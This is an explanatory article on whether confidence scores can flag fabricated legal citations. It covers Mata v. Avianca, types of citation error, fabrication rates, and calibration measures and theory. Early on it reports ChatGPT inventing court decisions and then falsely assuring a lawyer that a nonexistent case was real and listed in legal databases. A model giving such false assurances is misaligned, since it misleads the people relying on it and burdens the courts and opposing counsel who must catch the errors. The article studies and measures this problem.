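# Can a Language Model's Confidence Flag Fabricated Legal Content? Scoring Whole Documents for Invented Citations and Statements

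## What is fabricated legal content, and who could score a document for it?

Fabricated legal content is text that relies on law that doesn't exist, such as a case no court decided or a quotation no judge wrote. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, produce it often enough that courts in dozens of countries have had to deal with it. Checking every reference in every document takes time. One possible shortcut is a confidence score, a number from 0 to 1 meant to express how likely a citation, a statement or a whole document is to be correct. A court clerk with a hundred filings and one afternoon could start with the lowest-scoring ones, provided that lower scores do indicate a higher chance of error.

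The best-known case of this kind, *Mata v. Avianca*, includes a crude attempt at such a score. Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, saying that a metal serving cart had struck his knee on a flight from El Salvador to New York. Avianca asked a federal court in Manhattan to dismiss the claim because it was filed too late under the Montreal Convention, a treaty on airline liability. Steven Schwartz, who did the legal work on Mata's side, wanted authority for the argument that a bankruptcy had paused the time limit. According to Judge P. Kevin Castel's *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* (2023), Schwartz's firm had limited access to federal cases, so he turned to ChatGPT, which he thought was a kind of "super search engine". He told it to argue the point, then to provide case law, then to show him more cases. "The chatbot complied by making them up," Castel wrote. A colleague, Peter LoDuca, signed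 the filing without reading any of the cases it cited.

Two weeks later Avianca's lawyers told the court that they could not find most of the cited decisions. The court could not find them either and ordered LoDuca to produce copies. He submitted excerpts, which also came from ChatGPT. Six of the decisions did not exist. One was *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, supposedly a ruling of the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit, whose clerk confirmed that the court had never issued it.

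Schwartz asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was a real case. The reply was that it "does indeed exist" and that Westlaw and LexisNexis, the two big commercial legal databases, carried it. He also asked whether the other cases were fake, and got the same kind of assurance. His sworn accounts differ on when he asked. The first suggested that he had checked before submitting the cases to the court; the second placed the exchange after the judge had threatened sanctions, when he already suspected the answer was false. Castel treated the shifting story as evidence of bad faith and imposed a $5,000 penalty on the two lawyers and their firm. ChatGPT's reply was a stated confidence, meaning a confidence score that a model gives in words or figures when asked, and it amounted to a firm yes for a case that does not exist. One exchange with a 2023 chatbot is weak evidence about the models of late 2026,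 but it shows why a model's own assurance needs testing before anyone relies on it.

### How a model writes a citation

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, the model uses the text so far to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one, usually from among the more likely candidates, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Case citations are generated the same way, and nothing in this process checks that a cited case exists unless a developer has connected the model to a search tool or a database.

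An American case citation identifies a court opinion and where to find it. Castel cites, for example, *United States v. Reich*, 479 F.3d 179, 188 (2d Cir. 2007). The parties' names come first. "479 F.3d" is volume 479 of the Federal Reporter, third series; a reporter is a set of published court opinions. The opinion begins on page 179, and the cited passage is on page 188, the pinpoint page (or "pincite"). The parentheses give the court, here the appeals court for the Second Circuit, and the year. Decisions not printed in a reporter often have a Westlaw number instead, such as 2019 WL 1396975. Because the format is so regular, a model can write a correctly formatted citation to a case that doesn't exist.

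### Five kinds of error

In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) distinguish five types of error in court filings. All the examples below come from real filings except the wrong page number, which the researchers planted to test automatic checkers.

| Error | Example | What settles it |
|---|---|---|
| Non-existent citation | A litigant in Nevada cited "Graham v. Nyquist (1974)"; there is no such case | A lookup |
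| Case name mismatch | A lawyer gave *Tinch v. Video Indus. Servs.* the number 2019 WL 1396975, which belongs to *Dolberry v. Jakob* | A lookup that compares names |
| Incorrect pinpoint page | "830 F.3d at 514" becomes "830 F.3d at 511" | The opinion, with its page numbers |
| Misquotation | A filing quoted *Chambers v. NASCO* on courts' power "to police themselves"; the quotation is not in the decision | The text of the opinion |
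| Misrepresented content | A lawyer cited *Blackwell v. Eskin* for a rule about proving defamatory words; the opinion contains no such rule | A careful reading of the opinion |

A fabricated citation leads either to no case at all (a non-existent citation) or to a different case from the one named (a name mismatch). A misrepresented authority is a real source with a correct citation, but it does not say what it is cited for. The distinction matters because the two take different amounts of work to check. The Princeton researchers note in their summary of the work, *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, that a database lookup can identify fabricated citations, while the other three types require access to the opinion itself.

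Even the lookup needs some care. *Petersen v. Iran Air*, another of the invented *Mata* decisions, had the citation 905 F. Supp. 2d 121, which is where a real case, *United States v. ISS Marine Services*, begins. Software that checked only whether an opinion existed at that citation would have passed *Petersen*, so it has to compare the case names as well. A failed search in a free database may only mean that the database is missing the case.

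A lookup would also have missed much of what was wrong with the *Mata* filing. Some of the decisions it cited were real, but Castel found that only one of them and part of another supported the points for which Schwartz had cited them. The invented *Varghese* opinion also cited a real decision, *In re Rimstat*, by its correct name and reference, but treated it as relevant to bankruptcy stays when it concerns sanctions for attorney misconduct.

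A Delaware ruling of November 13, 2026, *Leiske v. Kidd*, shows how easily one type of fabricated content turns into another. According to *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026), a lawyer learned that his brief attributed nonexistent quotations to real cases. He filed a correction that removed the quotation marks but kept the inaccurate account of the cases, and the court ordered him to pay $2,500 personally. His edit turned a misquotation, which a text search of the opinion can expose, into misrepresented content, which someone has to find by reading the opinion.

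Besides these five faults, Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, a guide from the non-profit Free Law Project, also lists real cases that a later court has overturned and arguments that quietly hurt the client. Neither involves anything invented, so a score for correctness differs from a score for the absence of fabrication, and a document can deserve a high score on one and a low score on the other.

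### How often models fabricate

Liu and colleagues gave eight ChatGPT models the same 92 prompts, which asked for documents like those that had got filers into trouble. The models ranged from a GPT-3.5 release of late 2023 to GPT-5.1 of November 2025, and each had been the default in the free version of ChatGPT, which people without a lawyer are likely to use. They returned more than 8,000 case citations, or about eleven per document if each model answered each prompt once. The researchers checked every citation against Westlaw and CourtListener, the Free Law Project's open archive of opinions, and counted it as fabricated if the case did not exist or its name did not match its reference.

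The fabricated share was around 25% for the GPT-3.5 models. It fell to 1.23% for the best GPT-4o release of mid-2024, then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1. The rise is too large to attribute to chance (p = 0.001 by bootstrapping, which resamples the data many times to estimate how much the rates vary by chance). These figures are lower bounds on the total error because they exclude wrong pages, misquotations and misrepresented content.

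Over the same period, newer models put more citations into each document and drew them from less famous cases, which are harder to verify. The median case that GPT-3.5 cited had a citation count above 500, while the median for GPT-4o was as low as 105. The number of fabrications in a document depends on both the fabrication rate and the number of citations. A document with twenty citations would contain 1.3 fabricated ones on average at GPT-5.1's rate, compared with 0.25 at GPT-4o's lowest rate.

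GPT-5.1 is now a year old, though, and free default models were never the strongest available. More recently, *NitiBench+* (2026) tested 33 models on questions about Thai law and checked every statute section they cited. Without a search tool, the best models almost never invented a section, but GLM 5.3 Flash invented 14.9% of the sections it cited, and a version of it with extra legal training invented 11.1%. When the models had a search tool, the results depended on whether they used it. All 13 proprietary models had rates at or near zero, while some small models that rarely or never searched still invented up to 23.8% of the sections they cited.

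I would not carry those near-zero rates straight over to American briefs.

Statute sections form a smaller, more orderly set than two centuries of case law, and a drafting prompt calls for more citations than a question does. Still, the Thai results suggest that by late 2026 the rate depends heavily on which model a person uses and whether it searches.

Search does not make the output reliable, either. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article by Varun Magesh and colleagues, which found that legal research tools with built-in retrieval hallucinated on 17% to 33% of queries. These rates aren't comparable to the Princeton percentages, which are shares of citations. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) reports that in October 2026 a federal court dealt with filings that repeated legal propositions from one of Westlaw's AI tools. The person who wrote the filings admitted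 to never having checked those propositions.

### How often courts catch it

The fullest count of fabricated legal content in court cases is Damien Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database of decisions in which a court found or implied that a party had relied on hallucinated material. It held 2,334 cases when *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) profiled Charlotin on November 23, 2026. Most involve people representing themselves, but more than 800 involve licensed lawyers, according to Hicks. Coverage is best for the United States, where court records are easier to get. A separate British list, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026), reached 100 suspected and confirmed cases in October.

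The quarterly number of cases fell during 2026, from 462 to 435 to 376, with 117 logged so far in the fourth quarter. Charlotin largely credits better models and tools for the decline, and told Robert that he does not think there are that many cases, all things considered. Liu and colleagues described steady growth, but they wrote in the spring and plotted a cumulative total, which cannot fall. The decline may be somewhat smaller than it looks, because the fourth quarter is unfinished and recent cases can take a while to reach the database. Still, the number fell twice in a row between complete quarters, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the problem only gets worse.

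The database cannot provide a base rate, the share of all filings that contain a fabrication. It records only what courts noticed and wrote about, and Charlotin says that there are more fake citations outside it. It also does not count the filings that were sound. The base rate is needed to estimate how many false alarms a score would raise.

Penalties vary widely. The penalty in *Leiske* was $2,500, while Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* reports on a New York lawyer whose false AI citations had already led a federal judge to impose case-terminating sanctions. In autumn 2026 the judge ordered him to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered the problem. Those lawyers had done checking that he should have done himself. Lawyers have a duty to verify what they file, but Liu and colleagues observe that when they don't, the task passes to opposing counsel,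 law clerks and judges.

### Who could produce a score

Those people see much less than the person who drafted the document. Schwartz had access to the generating model, the model that wrote the text, while Avianca's lawyers and the judge had only the filing.

A generating model can provide information that doesn't appear in the document. When it writes "925 F.3d 1339", it assigns a probability to each token, which software can record. A user can ask it the same question ten times and check whether it names the same case each time. Researchers can also train a small classifier to look for signs of fabrication in the model's activations, the internal values it computes on the way to each token. Someone using an ordinary chat window can repeat a question but usually can't see the probabilities or activations. The company that runs the model, or a law firm that runs an open-weight model on its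 own machines, can use all three.

A reviewing model scores a finished text without access to the process that produced it. A court or an opposing lawyer could use one, because they typically do not know which model wrote the brief, what the prompt was, or whether a model was involved. The reviewing model computes its own probabilities and activations as it processes the text, but these depend on what it learned in training. If it learned little about Pennsylvania defamation law, it may give a low score to a sound citation from that field, and the score would then reflect the gap in the model's training more than the document's quality.

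Running the brief through the same model that wrote it only partly closes the gap, because the prompts and the earlier conversation are missing and people rewrite drafts before they file them. Human editing is a problem for scores computed during drafting too, since they would not reflect later changes such as the removal of the quotation marks in *Leiske*. A court would also depend on the filer to pass on such a score, and a filer whose own software had flagged the document would have little reason to disclose it. The drafter, though, can act on a low score before anyone else reads the document.

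## What does calibration measure, and why can a calibrated score fail to flag anything?

A confidence score is calibrated if it matches how often citations are real, so that about 80% of the citations scored 0.8 exist. It discriminates if fabricated citations score lower than real ones. Someone deciding which citations to look up first needs discrimination, and a score can be perfectly calibrated without having any.

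Suppose two scorers rate 100 citations, of which 80 are real and 20 are fabricated. Scorer A gives every citation 0.80, which is perfectly calibrated but useless for flagging because real and fabricated citations get the same score. Scorer B gives each real citation 0.99 and each fabricated one 0.90. Its scores are badly calibrated, but a rule that flags everything below 0.95 catches all 20 fabrications and no real citations.

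### Calibration and its average error

Formally, a score is calibrated if, for every value s that it takes,

P(correct | score = s) = s.

The left side is the probability that an item is correct, given that its score is s. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) illustrate the condition with 100 predictions, each with a confidence of 0.8, of which 80 should be correct. Scorer A meets the condition exactly.

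Most real scores take many different values, and too few items share any one of them to measure its accuracy. Researchers therefore sort the items into bins of similar scores and compare each bin's average confidence with the share of its items that are correct. The expected calibration error (ECE) averages these gaps, weighted by the number of items in each bin:

ECE = Σ (items in bin ÷ all items) × |accuracy of bin − average confidence of bin|.

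Scorer A has one occupied bin, with confidence 0.80 and accuracy 0.80, so its ECE is 0. With one bin for each distinct score, scorer B has a gap between confidence and accuracy of 0.01 for the real citations and 0.90 for the fabricated ones, so its ECE is 0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.90 = 0.188.

ECE depends on how the scores are binned. Guo and colleagues used 15 bins of equal width, which would separate B's two scores. With five bins, both scores would be in the same bin, with an average confidence of 0.972 and an accuracy of 0.80, and B's ECE would fall to 0.172 without any change to the scorer.

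A low ECE is also easy to get when errors are rare, as *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) points out. The best GPT-4o release in the Princeton tests fabricated 1.23% of its citations. A scorer that gave every one of those citations a confidence of 0.99 would have an ECE of about 0.002 and would flag none of the fabrications.

### The Brier score

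The Brier score is the average squared difference between the score and the outcome, where a correct item counts as 1 and an incorrect one as 0. Lower is better. Scorer A gets 0.8 × 0.20² + 0.2 × 0.80² = 0.16. Scorer B gets 0.8 × 0.01² + 0.2 × 0.90², or about 0.162. Scorer A therefore does very slightly better, even though it is useless for flagging errors.

Splitting the Brier score explains the near tie. Detommaso, Bertran and colleagues (2024), in *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs*, write it as the average squared calibration gap plus the variation in outcomes that remains among items with the same score. That remaining variation equals the total variation minus a quantity called resolution, which measures how far accuracy at each score departs from overall accuracy. So

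Brier score = calibration error + total variation − resolution.

The total variation is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 for both scorers. A has no calibration error and no resolution, so its total stays at 0.16. B has the maximum resolution, 0.16, because its scores separate the two kinds of citation completely, but its calibration error of 0.162 brings its total to 0.162. Someone with labeled examples can correct a calibration error afterwards, but can't use them to supply missing resolution.

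### Ranking, and the price of accepting fewer errors

AUROC measures discrimination directly. It is the probability that a randomly chosen correct item scores higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with ties counting half. The example contains 80 × 20 = 1,600 pairs of one real and one fabricated citation. Scorer A gives both citations the same score in every pair, so its AUROC is 0.5, the same as chance. Scorer B always scores the real citation higher, so its AUROC is 1. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so B's would still be 1 if it gave real citations 0.2 and fabricated ones 0.1.

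AUROC averages over all possible thresholds, but a person checking citations has to pick one. A risk-coverage curve shows the error rate at each threshold. It accepts items from the highest score down and plots the error rate among accepted items (risk) against the share accepted (coverage). With scorer A, the expected error rate is 20% at any coverage, because all the scores are tied. With scorer B, the error rate is zero for the first 80 citations accepted, about 11% at 90 and 20% at 100.

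Actual scores fall in between. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, simulated a well-calibrated score for a model that got 25% of its answers wrong. The AUROC was 0.71. To reduce the error rate among accepted answers to 5%, they had to reject 52% of the correct answers. In a batch of 100, they would accept about 38 answers and reject 62, of which 39 were correct. At an AUROC of 0.85, they still had to reject around 28% of correct answers, and this share became negligible only at 0.95 or above.

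According to Yona and colleagues, published AUROCs for realistic factual questions range from 0.70 to 0.85. Some of those results come from GPT-4 and GPT-4o-mini, so the range may be out of date. AUROCs also vary a lot by task. *Pinocchio* (2026), a trained uncertainty estimator for closed models, had AUROCs from 0.616 on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, to 0.995 on the benchmark LiveBench. The models' accuracy on each benchmark did not explain the differences. An AUROC from general knowledge questions is therefore a poor guide to how well a score would separate real legal citations from invented ones.

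In triage, a person has to spend time checking each rejected citation. *Calibrated Trust, Not Sharper Prediction* (2026) reports the share of cases that the system clears automatically, the share of errors that it sends to review, and the share that it misses. With a threshold of 0.95, scorer B clears 80 citations and sends all 20 fabrications to review. Scorer A sends all 100 citations to review at that threshold and clears all 100 at any threshold up to 0.80.

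### Recalibration

Recalibration replaces each score with a corrected one without changing the underlying model. It requires items that someone has marked as correct or incorrect and that the model did not train on. Three methods are common.

Temperature scaling adjusts a single number, the temperature T. For a yes-or-no score s, it divides the log-odds, ln(s ÷ (1 − s)), by T, so a T above 1 pulls scores toward 0.5. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) reports that the statistician Cox used this adjustment in 1958 to test whether probabilities were calibrated. It also shows that the adjustment works from the probabilities alone, without the model's raw outputs.

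Platt scaling multiplies the log-odds by a number a, adds a shift b and converts the result back to a probability. Isotonic regression fits the series of rising steps that comes closest to the observed outcomes and makes no other assumption about the shape.

Scorer B shows why the choice can matter. By the usual log-likelihood criterion, the temperature that best fits its 100 citations is about 2. Dividing the log-odds by 2 takes the square root of the odds, so 99 to 1 becomes roughly 10 to 1, or 0.91, and 9 to 1 becomes 3 to 1, or 0.75. Temperature scaling can never move the fabricated citations below 0.5. Platt scaling can shift them down, and isotonic regression moves the real citations to 1 and the fabricated ones to 0.

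| Scorer | Score for real / fabricated | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, before or after recalibration | 0.80 / 0.80 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.99 / 0.90 | 0.188 | 0.162 | 1 |
| B, temperature 2 | 0.91 / 0.75 | 0.223 | 0.119 | 1 |
| B, isotonic regression | 1 / 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Temperature scaling improves B's Brier score but worsens its ECE, which is one more reason not to rely on ECE alone. The results in the last row are perfect only for the citations used in the fit and would be worse for new ones.

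None of the methods helps scorer A. They turn one input value into one output value, and A has only one value to offer. More generally, a strictly increasing rescaling keeps every pair of items in the same order, so it changes the numbers without changing the AUROC. (Isotonic regression can flatten neighboring scores into ties, which may move the AUROC a little, but it never reverses a pair.)

Experimental results match the algebra. In *CRS-Bench* (2026), a test of models that read medical images, recalibration cut ECE by 54% to 77% while AUROC moved by about 0.001. In *Pinocchio*, AUROC fell on subject areas absent from the estimator's training data, and recalibration restored the calibration but not the lost discrimination. A vendor's claim that its legal score has been recalibrated is therefore little evidence that the score can detect fabrications.

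Recalibration can take few labels. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026) measured how many labeled items each method needed, per type of question, to bring average ECE below 65% of its original level. Temperature scaling needed 10, Platt scaling 20 and isotonic regression 80. With 40 or more items, Platt scaling overtook temperature scaling, which fits only a single number and so gained little from more labels.

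Those counts are too optimistic for rare errors. Mattei and Loureiro warn that if a calibration set happens to contain no mistakes, the best-fitting temperature drives the model toward complete certainty. At GPT-5.1's fabrication rate of 6.57%, about half of random samples of 10 citations would contain no fabrications. At GPT-4o's lowest rate, 29% of samples of 100 would contain none.

### When the numbers themselves matter

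A clerk who has time for 20 lookups can check the 20 items with the lowest scores without considering the exact values. Calibration matters when someone reads a score as a probability.

Setting a threshold to save time is one such case. Suppose that a drafter takes 5 minutes to look up a citation and 40 to replace a fabricated one discovered later. A lookup is worthwhile if the chance of fabrication times 40 exceeds 5, so the drafter should check anything scored below 0.875. Scorer B gives fabricated citations 0.90, so a drafter who takes its scores at face value would check nothing and later spend 800 minutes replacing the 20 fabrications. Scorer A's 0.80 would lead to 100 lookups, which take 500 minutes, so the drafter would save time by using A even though it can't rank citations. After isotonic regression, B would lead to only 20 lookups, which take 100 minutes. A drafter with labeled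 examples could get the same result by finding the 0.95 threshold directly.

A model that ranks single citations perfectly, as B does, can also misrank whole briefs when its scores are combined. If errors are independent, the probability that every citation in a brief is real is the product of the individual probabilities. With B's score of 0.99 for each real citation, a brief with twenty real citations scores 0.82, below the 0.90 of a brief whose only citation is fabricated. A court faces the same problem when it compares scores from two models and one tends to score higher than the other.

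### Calibration within groups

A score can be calibrated on average and still have large errors that cancel out. Suppose 50 of the 100 citations are to federal appeals courts, 2 of them fabricated, and 50 are to state trial courts, 18 of them fabricated. Scorer A's 0.80 is still right overall, but it is 0.16 too low for the federal citations, 96% of which are real, and 0.16 too high for the state ones, 64% of which are real.

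Such errors can lead checkers to review the wrong items. *Probably Approximately Correct Labels* (2025), on when to pay experts to label data, describes an extreme hypothetical case in which a model is always wrong but confident on one group of items, and always right but uncertain on another. Experts guided by the model's uncertainty would spend their time on the group that needs no checking.

Multicalibration asks for calibration inside every group on a list, where an item can belong to several groups at once:

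P(correct | score = s, item in group g) = s, for every listed group g.

Ursula Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced the idea in 2018, mainly with demographic groups in mind, and Detommaso and colleagues applied it to the confidence scores of language models. In their example, which is close to the legal problem, a score can be too high for academic citations and too low for the capitals of US states, yet perfectly calibrated over the two together.

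Their basic algorithm starts from any existing score and rounds it to a grid. It then searches all combinations of group and score value, such as "state trial court, scored 0.80", for the one that contributes most to the calibration error. It shifts the scores in that combination to match the observed accuracy and repeats the process until the remaining error is small for every group. Each correction also lowers the Brier score on the calibration data, apart from small rounding effects.

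Applying the correction to scorer A would give federal citations a score of 0.96 and state citations 0.64. The Brier score would fall from 0.16 to 0.134, and the AUROC would rise from 0.5 to 0.75. Rescaling alone can't create a signal, but this correction also uses new information, the court. That information only separates federal citations from the riskier state ones, so among the 50 state citations, the 18 fabrications would still get the same score as the 32 real ones.

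Detommaso and colleagues tested four small open models on general question sets, using 80% of each set for calibration and 20% for testing. On law questions, the average squared calibration error fell from 0.126 to 0.009 with grouping, but ordinary rescaling without groups reached 0.010. Most of the error on those questions was therefore a general bias that a simpler method could remove.

The basic algorithm also fitted noise, since some combinations of group and score contained very few items. The researchers got better results by pooling neighboring scores and by stopping once the error on separate validation data no longer fell. *Finding Errors Is Not Enough* (2026), a study of sentiment analysis, reports an ECE of 36.5 percentage points on a slice of only 15 Bosnian items, compared with 3 to 10 elsewhere, but treats the figure as too unstable to support any conclusion.

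For legal citations, multicalibration would need a set of citations that someone has checked, with enough in every group. It would also need group labels, such as court or jurisdiction, that software can assign to new citations. *One Threshold Does Not Fit All Languages* (2026) set a separate threshold for each language in a text classification task and found that 100 to 200 labeled examples per language were enough. At that rate, ten types of court would require 1,000 to 2,000 checked citations. That is feasible, because Liu and colleagues checked more than 8,000, about 1,000 for each of their eight models.

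The labeled examples must also resemble the documents being scored. In the language study, thresholds that should have covered 90% of cases covered only 80% in Moroccan Arabic when the labels came from the dataset's official development split. Detommaso and colleagues likewise say that their guarantee does not hold for prompts that differ from the calibration data or are designed to defeat it. A score calibrated on ChatGPT drafts from 2025 has no guarantee for briefs that lawyers wrote with other models and then edited.

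Labels that are easier to obtain may help. *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* (2026) measures and corrects group calibration using imperfect labels instead of a fully checked set. A failed search in a free case database could serve as such a label, though someone would have to estimate how often the search fails only because the database lacks the case.

Even within one topic, a calibrated score can hide large differences in accuracy. *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata, 2026) examined computer-security answers with confidence scores between 70% and 80%. Their average confidence was 76.1% and their accuracy was 74.7%, so the scores looked well calibrated. But only 50.0% of the answers were correct when the model's written reasoning had weighed several plausible answers, compared with 90.6% of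 the rest. Adding groups based on the reasoning lowered the Brier score by 4.5% to 15.0% across four question sets. A model's operator could use the reasoning this way, but a court couldn't, because it sees only the finished brief.

### What should evaluators report?

Several papers from 2026 disagree about which of these measures should take priority. In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) want every benchmark to report calibration alongside accuracy. They found no calibration results in the public reports on nine recent model families. They acknowledge that ECE depends on the choice of bins, is statistically biased, and can approach zero if a model always predicts its overall accuracy. They note that the Brier score can't be pushed toward zero that way but still requires marking every answer right or wrong. They consider AUROC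 less useful for deployment.

Their motivating example, however, supports discrimination, since it depends on flagging errors. They compare two models that are right 90% of the time and prefer the one whose confidence flags its 10% of errors. A model that gave all its answers 0.9 would be perfectly calibrated and flag none of them, as they recognize elsewhere with a constant score of 0.7. Yona and colleagues instead advise researchers to put measures of discrimination ahead of calibration, which is better advice for deciding what to check first.

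Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization*, also want calibration to become a main target, but object that ECE comes from classification, where a model picks from a fixed list. A language model writes free text, so someone must first decide what counts as one claim and when two wordings are the same answer. A citation is easier to judge than most text because it either leads to the named case or does not. It is much harder to give a yes-or-no answer on whether a paragraph describes that case fairly.

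Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026) argue in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* that calibrated scores need not behave like probabilities. A model must get the second step of a two-step question right to answer the whole question correctly, so its confidence in the whole question should never exceed its confidence in the second step when it is given the first answer. With a score based on repeated sampling, the model they tested broke this rule on 31% of questions. They also compared a Llama model with a version trained further on human preferences. Calibration improved in the second version, with error falling from 0.365 to 0.325, but AUROC worsened from 0.591 to 0.498, which is about chance. The size of the AUROC drop is uncertain because each task had only 200 questions.

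Their argument that a calibrated score always fails on the subset of wrong answers proves less than it seems to, because any score short of perfect knowledge fails there and nobody can pick out that subset in advance. The groups that matter in practice are those a user can identify beforehand, such as state trial courts.

AUROC can also make a score look better than it is. Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Enough*, simulated a scorer that used only the difficulty of each question and ignored the answer. It reached an ECE of 0.01 and an AUROC of 0.83. A legal equivalent would give low scores to every citation from an obscure court. It would do well on a mixed test set, where citations from obscure courts are more often fabricated, but could not distinguish real decisions from those courts from invented ones. Xia and colleagues therefore also test whether a score changes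 when the answer to the same question changes in meaning. Most of the ten methods they tried on real models did poorly. For citations, the corresponding test would pair real and fabricated cases from the same court, year and area of law.

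## Why can a model be confident in a case that does not exist?

Developers usually train a language model in two stages, and both can encourage confident fabrication. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across a huge collection of text, which favors plausible text whether or not it is true. The result is a base model. In post-training, developers adjust the base model to follow instructions and answer well, often by reinforcement learning, which rewards some outputs over others. Post-training often rewards a guess more than an admission of ignorance.

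### Facts that appear only once

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) proves a lower bound on how often a base model hallucinates, meaning that it produces plausible falsehoods. The proof uses an idealized setting in which all training documents are true, each contains at most one fact, and nobody prompts the model. The theorem covers arbitrary facts that no rule can predict from other facts, such as what someone ate for lunch last Tuesday, but not arithmetic, where a model can learn the rule.

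The proof relies on an estimate that I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing. Suppose a training set contains 1,000 mentions of court cases, and 150 cases are mentioned only once. If someone removes one mention at random, there is a 15% chance that its case appears nowhere else in the set. By the same logic, about 15% of new mentions should refer to cases that the set does not contain.

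A calibrated base model matches this proportion, so about 15% of the cases it mentions will be absent from its training data. But the data offer no clue about which unseen names belong to real cases, and plausible names far outnumber real ones. Nearly all of that 15% will therefore be invented. The full bound is

hallucination rate ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − 3e^(−s)/δ − √(6 ln(6/δ) ÷ n).

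Here n is the number of training documents, falsehoods outnumber facts by at least e^s to one, and the bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ. The bound also assumes that, given the training data, all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. With a million documents, a million falsehoods per fact and δ at 1%, the last two terms come to less than one percentage point. With 1,000 documents they exceed 15 points, so the example above illustrates the idea but is too small for the guarantee.

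Court citations fit this theory only in part. A model can't work out volume 479, page 179 from the name *United States v. Reich*. The year narrows down the volume, but the model has to memorize the page. If a trial court's order appears on one website and no later opinion cites it, its citation is close to an arbitrary fact seen once. A landmark case appears in thousands of opinions, so the theorem gives no reason to expect a model to get its citation wrong.

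Many published decisions probably fall between these extremes. Kalai and Vempala say that references to books and articles usually appear several times in training data, so statistics alone do not force a base model to invent them. They suggest limited model capacity as another possible cause of invented references. Later opinions and free websites also repeat court decisions, though developers reduce this repetition when they remove duplicate documents. Kalai and Vempala give no figures for case law, and their theorem does not show that ChatGPT had to invent *Varghese*.

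### Probable text and true statements

Calibration in this theorem concerns how often a model produces a statement compared with how often that statement occurs in natural text, whereas calibration of a confidence score concerns whether the statement is true. An obscure but real order might account for one in a billion statements, even though the probability that it exists is 1.

Two meanings of calibration are easy to mix up. *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (Miao and Kearns, 2025) explains calibration in terms of the share of statements that are factual at each level of confidence, but its formula measures how closely the model's output matches the distribution of text.

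An algorithm in Kalai and Vempala's paper shows why the difference matters. They use it to prove that their bound can't be much higher. It memorizes the training facts and also produces unseen statements at the rate of Good's estimate. In the example with 1,000 mentions, it would give each of the 300 known cases a probability of 0.85 ÷ 300, or about 0.3%. If there were ten million plausible unseen cases, each would get 0.15 ÷ 10,000,000, or 0.0000015%. The algorithm is close to calibrated over texts and fabricates about 15% of its cases, but a cutoff between the two probabilities would separate memorized cases from invented ones almost perfectly.

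The theorem therefore does not rule out that a model can recognize its own fabrications. Kalai and Vempala cite experiments that detected fabrications from a model's probabilities, its activations or its answers to follow-up questions.

The same cutoff would work less well on a brief that a lawyer wrote. If the lawyer's citations followed the same distribution as the training data, about 15% of them would be to real cases the model had never seen, and the cutoff would flag all of that 15%.

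### Could a model avoid fabrication by giving up calibration?

Miao and Kearns tested the relationship by controlling how often facts appeared in training. They trained simple word-pair models on 10,000 movie facts at a time, each listing an actor, co-star, film, director, genre and year. The hallucination rate rose with the share of facts seen once, as the theory predicts. It was about 0% when that share was 0% and about 50% when it was 100%.

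They then deliberately made the models less calibrated by repeating some training examples, which shifted probability toward facts the models had already seen. Repeating as little as 5% of the examples cut hallucinations by up to 40%. In fine-tuned language models, the reduction was statistically significant in six of eight configurations. This result doesn't count against calibrated confidence scores, because the repetition changed how often the models produced each statement.

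Giving up calibration may not prevent hallucination. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, replaced calibration with a simpler property, the probability that a model produces anything outside its training data. Under assumptions similar to Kalai and Vempala's, they proved that a model with this property hallucinates with high probability, even if it is miscalibrated. They also proved that more training data alone can't remove the problem. In this setting, a model that only repeats its error-free training data never hallucinates, but it also can't say anything new.

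Das and Srivastava also point out that the framework does not account for what a statement means. A statement counts as a fact if the source of the training documents could produce it, so a new and correct summary of a real opinion could count as a hallucination if that source would never produce it. The theory is better suited to whether a cited case exists than to whether a document misrepresents it.

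### From writing to classifying

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extended the theory to prompts and to answers such as "I don't know". Their main step connects writing valid text to recognizing it. They imagine a test in which half the statements come from natural, error-free text and half are picked at random from all plausible falsehoods. They label a statement valid when the base model gives it a probability above 1/E, where E is the number of plausible falsehoods.

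Suppose that 4% of the falsehoods lie above this cutoff. The model gives each of them a probability of more than 1/E, so together they make up at least 4% of its output. Suppose also that true statements below the cutoff make up 6% of natural text. A calibrated model then puts about 6% of its output below the cutoff, and almost all of that is false, because there are few true statements and each has a tiny probability there. The model's error rate is therefore at least about 10%. The classifier's error rate is the average of 4% and 6%, or 5%, because each half of the test counts equally. In general,

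generation error ≥ 2 × classification error − (number of valid statements ÷ number of falsehoods) − calibration gap.

The calibration gap is the difference between the share of model output that lies above the probability cutoff and the share of natural text that does. It should be small after pretraining, because if it were large, scaling all the probabilities above the cutoff up or down would reduce the training loss.

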